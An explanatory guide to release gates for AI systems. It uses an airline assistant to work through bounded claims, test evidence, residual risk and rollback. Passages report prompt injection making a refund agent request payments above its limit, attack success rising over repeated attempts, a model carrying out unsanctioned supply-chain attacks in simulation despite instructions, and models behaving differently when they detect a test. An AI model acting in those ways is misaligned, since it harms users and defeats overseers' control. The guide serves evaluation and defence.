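# Questions to answer before an AI system goes live: scope, evidence, remaining risk and the ability to stop

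## What a release gate decides

A release gate is the point at which an organisation decides whether to allow an AI system to serve real users, restrict it, or hold it back. After release, mistakes affect customers, patients or benefit claimants instead of just taking up the development team's time. The organisation sets the gate's conditions in advance, and a named person or board decides whether the system meets them. Organisations use gates for a first launch, and again when they want to give a system more users or more powers.

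An airline might want an assistant on its website that answers passengers' questions about fares, baggage and refunds from the airline's policy documents. The assistant can also look up a booking and start a refund. Most people would use "the AI" to mean the language model, a program that a supplier trained on large amounts of text and that writes the replies. But the service passengers use also includes the written instructions that precede every conversation (the prompt), the policy documents, the software through which the model reads bookings and issues refunds (its tools), the limits on those tools (its permissions), the filters on its replies, the servers, and the staff who take over when a conversation goes wrong.

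All of this makes up the assembled service, which the release gate approves or blocks. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint on evaluating AI systems, calls it the "configured system" and says to judge it as a whole because a model with good benchmark scores can still be deployed with a tool that moves money, an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality and a monitor that nobody is responsible for. At the airline, an outdated policy document can make a good model give wrong answers, and a refund tool without a payment limit can turn a wrong answer into a wrong payment.

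### The risk that remains

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines a risk as an uncertain future event that affects an organisation's objectives. For the airline, one such event is the assistant promising a passenger a discount that does not exist. As safeguards, the airline can show the relevant policy page beside each answer, cap the refunds that the assistant may start, and send large ones to a member of staff. Residual risk is the risk that remains after those safeguards, when each is credited only with the effect it has been shown to have. If nobody has tried to get a refund past the cap, the airline does not yet know how well the cap works.

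The toolkit gives four ways to treat a risk. The airline can avoid it by leaving refunds out of the assistant, limit it with the cap, transfer it through insurance or a clause in the supplier's contract, or accept it. At a gate, risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk, under conditions and until an expiry date. Signing that decision does not make the assistant more accurate, so Srivastava does not allow a team to record acceptance or transfer as a reduction in harm.

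An organisation may well carry the risk of an AI system even if nobody has signed for it. Paul (2026), in *The AI Governance Handbook*, describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a bereavement policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for 812 Canadian dollars in damages. Formal acceptance of the risk would not have changed who had to pay, but it means that someone with authority considers the risk while they can still refuse the release.

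### Three records that teams often merge

Test teams often report that "it passed", which can refer to what happened in the tests, what somebody concluded from them, or the fact that the service is going live. Srivastava keeps a separate record for each.

The test result contains counts and traces. If testers ask the airline's assistant 25 questions about bereavement fares and it answers all of them correctly, the result contains the questions, the replies, the score and the version of the service that gave the replies.

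Judging what the result shows is a separate step from scoring, and the judgment can be less favourable than the score. Suppose the airline decided before testing that it would tolerate at most one wrong answer in ten. By Srivastava's calculation, it takes 29 clean trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten, provided that the trials are independent and resemble what passengers really ask. Twenty-five trials are too few, so the claim that the assistant answers these questions well enough is unresolved, even though none failed. Srivastava allows four verdicts on a claim: supported (for stated versions, users and conditions only), refuted, unresolved (which does not mean safe), and not applicable (with a written reason).

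The third record is the decision to release, which the judgment does not settle. Even if the testers ask more questions and the results support the claim about bereavement fares, the airline may hold the assistant back because nobody has tested the refund tool, or because the call centre cannot take over difficult conversations during the summer peak. It may also release the assistant on a small scale while some claims remain unresolved. Either way, the airline records who decided, on what conditions and how long the decision applies.

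Separate records of the tests, their interpretation and the release decision help investigators when something fails. If the only record left is a green mark in a status report, they cannot tell whether the tests were poor, somebody read too much into good tests, or a manager knew about a gap in the evidence and approved the release anyway.

### The possible decisions

A gate with only "yes" and "no" pushes people towards "yes", since "no" throws away months of work over what may be a small defect. Srivastava's five "dispositions" (deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop) leave more room. In plain words they are:

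- Release. The service runs within its stated boundary, on the stated evidence, until the authorisation expires. To keep it running after that date, somebody has to decide again and write a new record.
- Release with restrictions. The service runs within written limits on its scope, its exposure, the period and the group of users, while some of the evidence is incomplete. The airline might let the assistant answer baggage questions for members of its loyalty scheme for thirty days, with the refund tool switched off.
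- Refer upward. The decision exceeds the authority of the person at the gate, or the state of the evidence calls for someone more senior. Until that person decides, nothing runs beyond what the organisation has already authorised.
- Fix and retest. The organisation does not extend the use of the service. The team repairs the fault and somebody independent tests again.
- Withdraw. The organisation takes the service, or one capability of it, out of use, either until it has resolved the problem or for good.

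While a new version of the assistant is held for referral or repair, an older version that is already serving passengers under a valid authorisation can keep running.

### Where the practice comes from

Gates are older than the current generation of AI, and they grew out of several trades with different worries.

US federal agencies have a formal release gate called the authorisation to operate. Butler and Douglas, who wrote a guide to it for software teams, describe it as a senior official's formal decision to authorise an information system and explicitly accept the risk of running it. The underlying security control, which ATO Pathways reproduces, requires this decision before the system starts operating. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses the concept throughout.

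Internet companies adopted release gates because they feared outages. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a small group of experienced engineers first volunteered to advise teams in "launch reviews" days or weeks before a product went out. In 2004 Google staffed a full-time team to review launches and sign off those it judged safe. Every question on the team's checklist had to be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster, and at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval. One engineer used the checklist for 350 launches in three and a half years.

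Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, available in a slightly abridged version from about 2005, covers server capacity, machine and network failures, security reviews, monitoring, third-party systems and gradual rollout to live traffic. It has no item on whether what the service tells users is true. That omission was reasonable for a map or mail service, but false answers are the most likely failure for the airline's assistant, so an AI release gate cannot simply reuse the older list.

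Google also found that engineers tend to sidestep a release process they consider too burdensome, especially when a deadline is close. It therefore gave low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. These were launches such as a feature that needed no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10%, and by 2008 they made up 30% of reviews. Even so, by Google's own account, the difficulty of launching a small new service there had become legendary by 2009.

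A related practice, the production readiness review, governs a handover. In Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, the engineers who specialise in keeping services running agree to take on a service only if it passes this review. In GitLab's *Production Readiness Review*, the reviewer decides whether a proposal's author has supplied enough information, but the author remains responsible for putting the service into production. An outsider told that a service "went through readiness review" would have to ask whether the reviewers took on any responsibility for it.

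The safety case comes from engineering. Srivastava defines it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Unlike a checklist, it requires someone to argue from the evidence to the conclusion, and a critic can attack a particular step. "The ML Test Score", which Eric Breck and four co-authors presented at an IEEE conference on big data in 2017, is a rubric for assessing whether machine-learning systems are ready for production and for reducing technical debt (the extra work that software shortcuts cause later). It predates today's language-model services, with their prompts, tools and outside suppliers.

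### Two question lists of 2026

The UK Government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (May 2026), a "reference operating model", contains the most detailed recent set of gate questions for public services. It divides the life of a service into four phases and puts a gate at each. Under this model, a team must not treat a good pilot as proof that the service is ready to go live.

| Phase | Question at the gate | Some of the expected evidence | Possible outcomes |
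|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is this use of AI worth pursuing, and can the team identify the risk? | Prototype results, a log of failure types, a comparison with a manual or rule-based alternative | Prepare the managed beta, change direction, stop |
| Managed beta | Is the service safe for a limited group under controlled conditions? | Tests on representative scenarios, a privacy assessment, a rollback plan | Move to beta, fix, pause |
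| Beta | Is it safe with real users, while conditions are still controlled? | A log of a rollback rehearsal, instructions for incidents, a plan for monitoring unequal effects on different groups | Prepare to go live, fix, pause |
| Live | Is it safe and reliable at full scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | On-call arrangements, live dashboards, audit logs, a fallback if the supplier fails | Go live, limited live, delay, reassess |

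At the last gate, assessors ask the team five more questions: who can pause, disable or roll back the AI component, how the team approves model updates, what happens if the supplier fails, whether AI is still the most cost-effective way to meet the need, and what evidence the team will keep for a later reassessment. The model has a four-point scale for the answers. "We have tested this" earns one point, while an answer earns four if it gives the finding, the control that deals with it, the owner of that control and when the team will revise it. For the airline's assistant, a good answer about pausing would include the name of someone who can pause it, a deputy for the night shift and how long the last rehearsal took.

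Scrutiny rises with the stakes, as it did at Google. The model sorts services into four risk tiers, and teams in the lower two can use pre-approved patterns without their own board review. Advice to citizens that has real consequences belongs in the third tier, which requires sign-off from a departmental board, so a public-sector counterpart of the airline's assistant could well end up there.

The model has less official standing than its wording suggests. It sets out seven "mandatory" commitments for every AI-enabled service in the UK public sector and describes its guidance as centrally endorsed. But the index page that lists it, the UK Government's *AI Technology Enablement*, has a notice saying that the page is an alpha version, is not an official GOV.UK page and is only for developing content for future publication. The same index lists the risk toolkit. Departments can borrow the questions,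 but on this evidence nobody should cite the model as a rule in force. The model is also inconsistent about who approves go-live, which a release gate needs to settle above all. Its table of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the service, accountable for the decision and gives the departmental assurance board a consulting role. Elsewhere in the model, the same board "approves go-live", so a department that adopts the text will have to decide which of them has the final say.

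R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, Vishal Kumar Srivastava, dated 5 November 2026. It is more a specification of what a decision record must contain than a questionnaire, and it sets eight rules that a full or restricted release must satisfy. It gives more detail than the UK model on how a test result supports a claim and on harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, the airline's assistant could apply a harsh refund policy exactly as written and still leave a bereaved passenger worse off.

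Srivastava describes most of R-BED's components as standard practice in a new combination and acknowledges that none of them has been empirically validated. The preprint's only worked example is invented. It proposes seven hypotheses for others to test, but nobody has tested them yet. One is that the rules block releases that experts would also call unsupported, without blocking many that experts would support. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED's distinctions are useful, but the preprint provides no evidence that teams who follow the method release safer services.

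### The questions in working order

The two lists overlap enough to combine into one short sequence. The order matters because the team has to define the service before anyone can check that the tests ran on the right one, and someone has to estimate the remaining risk before anyone can accept it. The last question can also reopen earlier ones. If operators find that they cannot stop the service, the estimate of the remaining risk was too low, and the person who accepted it has to decide again.

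1. What does the team claim about the service, for which version, users and tasks, and for how long?
2. Did the tests run on the assembled service that will go live?
3. Can someone outside the team check which evidence belongs to this release?
4. What risk remains after the safeguards, counted at the strength they have demonstrated?
5. Who accepts that risk, under what conditions and until what date?
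6. Can operators restrict, roll back or stop the service, and have they tried?

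## What is being claimed, for which service and for how long

A release claim is what the team wants whoever decides on the release to believe about the service. A complete claim has eight parts: the version of the service, its users, the tasks it may and may not do, its permissions, the conditions it operates in, a criterion with a threshold, a start date and an end date. This detail is needed because a claim, as Srivastava defines it, is "an observable acceptance boundary", so someone should be able to look at what the service did and tell whether it stayed inside that boundary.

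### From "the assistant is safe" to a claim that can fail

No test can disprove the claim "the assistant is safe", because whoever made it can always say that a bad answer doesn't count as unsafe. The airline can make the claim testable by revising it one part at a time.

1. Name the harm. "The assistant does not mislead passengers about bereavement fares." Testers now know what to look for, and nobody can excuse a wrong fare by pointing to the polite tone of the reply. But one wrong answer refutes this version, and a language model will produce one sooner or later.
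2. Add a criterion with a threshold. "At most one in ten of its answers about bereavement fares is wrong", where a wrong answer promises or denies a discount contrary to the policy in force. This ends later arguments about what counts as an error and how many are too many.
3. Add the version. "Release 14 of the website assistant" prevents the team from borrowing good results from release 12, which used the same model with a different prompt.
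4. Add the users. "Signed-in members of the loyalty scheme who write in English" excludes people who have never flown with the airline and may ask quite different questions.
5. Add the tasks, including the excluded ones. "It answers questions about fares and baggage, and passes questions about visas, medical clearance and compensation to staff." Without this part, another department could add compensation claims in week two because the assistant "has been through the gate".
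6. Add the permissions. "It can read the member's own booking but cannot change it or start a refund." A wrong answer costs more when the assistant can also pay out on it, so the claim must not survive the day someone switches the refund tool on.
7. Add the operating conditions. "The policy pages are less than 24 hours old, staff are on duty to take over, and there are at most 2,000 conversations a day." This stops the airline from relying on daytime results at three in the morning.
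8. Add the dates. "From 2 November to 1 December 2026" prevents anyone from citing the claim next spring.

The assembled claim reads:

> From 2 November to 1 December 2026, release 14 of the website assistant answers questions about fares and baggage from signed-in loyalty members who write in English. It can read the member's own booking but cannot change it or start a refund, and it passes visa, medical and compensation questions to staff. At most one in ten of its answers about bereavement fares is wrong, as long as the policy pages are less than 24 hours old, staff are on duty and traffic stays within 2,000 conversations a day.

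A real release needs several such claims, which can share everything except the criterion. For some criteria, no rate of violations is tolerable. The airline would not accept one conversation in ten revealing another passenger's booking. Srivastava calls a claim with this kind of criterion categorical, meaning that a single violation refutes it.

The wording of a claim also determines which event counts as a violation. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, testers plant instructions in documents that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. In 3 of 20 trials, the agent requests a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim that a planted note cannot override the refund policy, but not the claim that a check on the server rejects refunds above the limit, because the agent's request is not yet a payment.

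Each added part makes the claim easier to refute but also narrower, so a team could write a claim about the easiest passengers and then launch to everyone. The person at the gate should check that the service enforces every boundary in the claim. If the claim covers only signed-in members, the website must refuse everyone else. If it excludes refunds, the airline should disconnect the refund tool instead of telling the model in the prompt not to use it, because Srivastava counts a limit on authority only when something other than the model enforces it. Passing visa questions to staff is harder to enforce because the model itself may have to recognise them, so that boundary needs its own claim and test.

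### Why the threshold comes before the test

Srivastava counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the team set the threshold before testing. Suppose the airline tests first, finds that 8% of the answers are wrong, and then declares 10% acceptable. If the tests had found 12%, it might well have declared 15% acceptable, so the test could hardly have stopped the release. The team should set the scoring rule and the test questions at the same time as the threshold, and date the record so that an outsider can check the order of events.

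The threshold should reflect what the organisation can tolerate. If twenty members a day ask about bereavement fares, a threshold of one wrong answer in ten allows two a day, and staff who review the conversations can ring both people back. At 400 questions a day it allows forty, so a threshold is only valid for a particular level of use. Srivastava sets 10% for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and notes that a general release would need a far lower figure.

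Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because the argument has to change as the system changes. A threshold that holds for one test and one period avoids this problem, because the airline can set a different one at renewal, as long as it does so before seeing the new score.

A threshold can also stop being useful when models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests for that model are "fully saturated" in this way, and that the developer is "going on vibes" instead. A team in that position needs a harder test before its next gate.

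### Choosing the period

If a claim has no end date, nothing prompts a review when it stops being true. The people who know that the fare rules have changed have no reason to reread last year's release file. *AssuranceOps*, an article from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes how written safety arguments also stop matching the system when teams maintain them by hand and update them only occasionally.

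Even carefully worded judgments can become outdated within weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on pre-release tests dated 24 July, the developer Anthropic wrote that it had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). By 22 September, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing a report from August. The two ratings do not cover exactly the same thing, but a customer who had copied "very low" into a release file in July would have needed to check it again.

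How long a claim can safely run depends on how fast four things change.

The model is the easiest part to track. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Opus 5 followed after 57 days and Opus 5.5 after another 60, so a 90-day claim made at the launch of Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 would still have been running when the next model arrived. A customer can stay on the version it tested for as long as the supplier offers it, but the safeguards around that version may change. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) while it works to reduce false alarms. When it narrows that margin, some requests that the service used to block will go through under the same model name.

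The data may change faster than the model. New winter fare rules can change the right answers to half of the airline's test questions even if the software stays the same.

People use a service differently as they get used to it. DNV's example is an autonomous ship whose operators come to rely on the automation in unexpected ways. At the airline, passengers who received correct answers in the first week may stop opening the policy page beside each answer, and the airline had counted that page as a safeguard.

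Attackers benefit from time because they can keep trying. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating software through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An airline that tests each attack only once therefore learns little about its risk over a period in which an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

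To set an end date, the team can write down the next likely change in each of the four and ask whether anybody would notice it. Software can detect a new model version or an edited prompt, so the team can make such a change an invalidation trigger, an event that ends the claim early. Nobody receives an alert when passengers grow careless or attackers improve, so the claim should last no longer than the airline is willing to go without checking for those changes. It should also end no later than the earliest expiry date among the evidence it depends on.

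Srivastava's refund agent has a 30-day authorisation. It ends early if a refund above the limit goes through, if the model, a tool or the authorisation service changes version, or if a drill fails. He suggests maximum periods, only as illustrations, ranging from 90 days where consequences are serious and controls are weak or evidence is stale, to 365 days where consequences are minor. He concedes that his scheme misses the cumulative effect of many changes that are each too small to set off a trigger, which is a good reason to keep an end date even when the triggers are thorough. A period can also be too short. If retesting takes three weeks, a team with a 30-day claim may be tempted to renew it without reading it.

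### One statement from a system card

Suppliers publish a great deal about the safety of their models, and teams like to quote it at the gate. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports, the model "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5". The airline would care about this, since its assistant reads text that other people wrote. Set against the eight parts, the statement looks like this:

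| Part | What Anthropic states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, Claude Opus 5.5 | The prompt, tools and filters of any particular service |
| Users | Nothing | Who uses the service, and who might attack it |
| Tasks | Prompt-injection tests, in a passage about agents that write code or operate a computer | Customer service; any excluded task |
| Permissions | Nothing | What the agent could read, send or spend once an attack succeeded |
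| Operating conditions | The passage describes tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production | The number of attempts per attack, the languages, the kinds of document |
| Criterion | Similar to or better than Opus 5 | The actual success rate, the margin that counts as "similar", and whether Anthropic fixed it before testing |
| Start date | The date of the card, 22 September 2026 | The dates of the tests |
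| End date | Nothing | When to stop relying on the result |

The detailed results behind a summary can fill some of these gaps. According to VentureBeat, the card for Opus 4.6 broke down attack success by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. But Anthropic cannot provide details of the airline's users, permissions or dates.

The criterion is the weakest part of the claim for a go-live decision, because it compares two models without setting a limit. The comparison helps a customer choose between them, but if Opus 5 failed too often for the airline's purposes, a model that performs similarly does too. Comparisons also get stronger as people repeat them. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, changes the card's "similarly or better" to "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". It also omits the card's next point, that in some circumstances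 the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

### Why a customer cannot inherit the statement

The airline would run Anthropic's model inside a different service, and a model's test results can depend on the service around it. In browser tests of Opus 5, prompt injection succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this holds only with Auto Mode, a product feature that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. The zero therefore doesn't apply to an airline that connects the model to its own software without these safeguards.

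A fix can also be made entirely outside the model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It dealt with these problems largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. A company that sends requests to the model from its own software writes its own prompt, so it does not get the fix.

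The model named in a request may not be the one that answers it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

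An outside evaluation fills the gap only if it tested what the customer needs to know. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access. It examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated AI research at Anthropic and whether the new model would now do so. METR said it had not verified compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessed the model's alignment. Its summary is a good example of a bounded claim, but it provides no evidence about how the model would answer questions on bereavement fares.

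The airline's service may well be safer than Anthropic's, because its assistant can only read one booking, while Anthropic's agent can use a whole computer. The airline can use the card to choose a model and decide what to test first, but it still has to make its own claim about its service.

### Top claims and operating domains

A safety case also starts from a bounded claim. Its top claim is about the whole system, and narrower claims and evidence support it. The definition that Feakins and colleagues quote limits the top claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". DNV's top claim for its autonomous ship is that the ship can navigate safely in fog. This rests on the narrower claims that the vision model copes with reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions. The top claim can use the word "safely" because the narrower claims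 specify what would refute it. The airline could likewise use "the assistant is acceptably safe for loyalty members' fare and baggage questions in November" as its top claim, with the claim about bereavement fares below it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The numbering lets critics dispute one claim without disputing the whole report. But a test can refute a claim that something is "unlikely" or "low" only if those words are defined in terms of something observable.

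Feakins and colleagues argue that too many safety cases for advanced AI cover only a deployment period and amount to saying that the developer tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. The same warning applies to the release claim. It covers a limited period because somebody must decide again when that period ends, but the team should also be able to explain which design decisions make the claim likely to hold.

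In automated driving, the operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which a vehicle may drive itself. A car might do so only on dry motorways below a set speed, and hand over to the driver or pull over when it leaves those conditions. The airline's claim likewise depends on policy pages being less than 24 hours old, so the service needs a rule for older pages, such as showing the page without an answer from the model.

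*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots and other hardware, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a configuration, a set of tasks, an environment, a structure of authority and a body of evidence. It recommends automated driving as a reference but calls the analogy incomplete, partly because general-purpose robots must interpret open-ended instructions. Text assistants have the same difficulty. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but the airline has no instrument to detect that someone asking about a "family emergency fare" is about to buy a non-refundable ticket to a funeral.

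### When nobody can list the uses

An airline's website assistant has a fairly narrow job, but a general assistant for a company's whole staff may draft letters, check a contract and rewrite a spreadsheet in a single day. Nobody can list its tasks in advance, so a release claim with a list of permitted tasks seems either false or useless. Srivastava accepts the underlying point that a list of possible failures includes only those its writers can imagine.

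The best reply is to limit what the assistant can do, how much of it, and for whom. Srivastava's "authority envelope" sets such limits on actions. It lists the tools and data that an agent may use and sorts every action by how easily someone can undo it: no outside effect, automatically reversible, reversible with effort, or irreversible. It also sets the level at which a person must approve the action, and stops an agent from passing on authority that it does not have. Caps on the number of users and on actions per day limit the exposure. The company can then claim that the assistant cannot send an email outside the company without approval, whatever anyone asks of it. Testers can try to refute that claim without knowing what the staff will use the assistant for.

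This works for actions but much less well for advice. An answer in a chat window has no outside effect on Srivastava's scale, but an employee may sign a bad contract because of it, and Air Canada's chatbot caused damage through its words alone. Capping the number of users means fewer people receive bad advice, but it doesn't improve the advice. Srivastava makes the same point about releasing a service to a small percentage of traffic. An approval step helps only if the approver has the time and knowledge to refuse.

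Without a description of the tasks, the company also cannot test a claim such as "at most one answer in ten is wrong", because it has no defined set of questions to sample from. It can define one by running a small pilot, sorting the actual requests into categories and limiting its claim about quality to those categories. It can also name the few areas in which a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as dismissals, medical advice and legal deadlines, and either test them separately or exclude them. A general assistant cannot be expected to come with a complete list of tasks, but it still needs a partial one.

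### Answers that should fail the gate

- "It runs on Opus 5.5, which the supplier has tested." This describes one component and makes no claim about the service.
- "We always use the latest version." The service can then change after the decision without anyone deciding again.
- "It scored 92%, which we think is good enough." If nobody can produce a threshold with an earlier date, the score decided the threshold.
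- "It's better than the old one." This is enough only if the old one met a stated limit and the new one serves the same users with the same permissions.
- "Staff know not to use it for that." An exclusion that exists only in a training slide is not a boundary of the service.
- "The approval lasts until the next major change." Somebody has to define "major", and the claim still needs a date for the changes that nobody notices.
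- "We can't say what people will use it for." The team should then be able to say what the assistant cannot do, who can reach it, and which kinds of advice it has tested.

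## Did the tests run on the service that will go live

The airline's claim is about release 14 of its assistant. The test report reviewed before launch may cover a different version, such as the same model running on a developer's laptop with last month's policy pages and a refund tool that only simulates payments. There can be good reasons to test such a version, but its results aren't evidence about release 14 until somebody explains why they apply to it.

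A tested service and a live one can differ in eight respects: the model checkpoint, the system prompt, the safeguards, the tools and permissions, the documents the model draws on, the serving software and hardware, the load, and the users. Each difference causes its own kind of failure, and a test that finds one kind can easily miss the others.

### The model

A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A supplier may offer several checkpoints under similar names, or reassign a name such as "latest" to a new checkpoint. The airline could then test one checkpoint and launch with another, which may make mistakes that the first did not.

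Meta also released a different version of its model Llama 4 Maverick from the one people had judged in public. In April 2025 the judged version held second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. With a correction for length and formatting it was fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement of 8 April, reproduced on the blog of software developer Willison (2025), LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

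Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement, which Willison also reproduces, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". But those words come in the middle of a sentence praising Maverick, and anyone who remembers only the name and the number will attribute the score to the wrong model.

Meta had also tested many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the leaderboard, counted 27 private Meta models on it in March 2025, just before the release. Testing many versions inflates the best score even if nobody swaps the model afterwards. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. An airline team gets a smaller version of this effect if it tries a dozen prompts and reports the best score. It should retest the winning prompt on new questions and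 use that second score for the go-live decision.

To catch a changed checkpoint, the team can ask the supplier for a dated version name and, shortly before release, send a fixed set of questions to the live address. Replies vary at random, so the team has to compare failure rates instead of wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 435 questions for each version.

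### The prompt and the software around the model

Anyone with access can change a prompt in a minute. If someone in marketing adds "always try to find a solution for the passenger" the day before launch, the assistant may start promising exceptions to the fare rules, even though the model and the policy pages are the same as in the tests. The team should record the full text that the live service sends to the model, compare it with the text from the tests, and rerun the test questions if they differ. Comparing only the prompt files is not enough, because the software often adds the date, the passenger's name and passages from documents before it sends the text.

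The software, called a harness in testing, also controls what the model remembers from one step to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The first, the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra reached 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high", which is at least one step lower, but the gap remains large at equal effort.

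| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Both headline scores are valid, for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different suppliers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its supplier built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports 99.9%, which many people compared with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it published this comparison too. Sol also does better with such features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores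 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score.

If the airline's website sends the model only the visible conversation, its setup is closer to the Standard harness, and the airline should not expect the quality or costs of the other harness. It can find out what to expect by running its tests through its own website software, including long conversations in which a passenger refers back to something said ten messages earlier.

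### The safeguards

Filtering may differ between testing and launch. The team may test with a filter that an engineer later switches off because it slows the replies, so wrong promises it used to stop now reach passengers. Or the team may test without the filter and discover after launch that it blocks every message containing the word "died", which makes the assistant useless for bereavement fares. The team can detect both faults by sending two small sets of messages along the route that live messages will take, one of replies that the filter must stop and one of harmless questions that it must let through.

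The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Astra entirely in simulation before the public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the set-up. AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block unauthorised activity, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

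Results from this configuration can show what the filters will have to deal with, but not how often an attempt would get past them in the public service. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that service combines refusals trained into the model with classifiers around it and later detection of abuse. In a later report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that its own results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance where the safeguards are active.

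A test with a filter switched off may still not show the worst case. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and AISI considered this the main limitation of its September results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI (2026) also found that raising the limit on computation changes how capable an agent appears. If a model fails at something under a low limit, that is weak evidence that it will also fail in a service with a higher one.

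### Tools, permissions and documents

Test tools tend to be faster and more reliable than real ones. For example, a simulated refund tool responds immediately and always succeeds, but the real payment system sometimes takes so long that the assistant tries again and the passenger receives two refunds. Testers can find this fault by deliberately making the simulated tool slow or unavailable and counting the resulting payments.

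The test and live accounts can have different permissions without anyone noticing, because a model that never tries to use an extra permission behaves exactly like one that doesn't have it. Release 14 is supposed to read bookings without changing them. If the test account is read-only but the live account has inherited wider permissions from an older project, every test will pass even though the live service is able to change bookings. The airline should check this without the model, by having an engineer log in with the live service's credentials, try to change a test booking, and confirm that the booking system rejects the change.

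Professional evaluators make such mistakes too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. A setup error then gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore apply to an attacker who is already inside the network, and AISI plans a separate test that starts from outside.

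Outdated documents can cause an assistant to give wrong answers that look right. *The Biggest AI Governance Risks Begin After Deployment* (Tyagi, 2026), an article by an engineer who runs AI infrastructure, describes an assistant that found the right procedure throughout testing. Weeks after launch, the policy team uploaded a new version of the procedure, but the old one was still in another document store. The assistant kept using the old version because its wording was closer to the employees' questions. Every answer would have passed a test that checks only whether answers match their sources.

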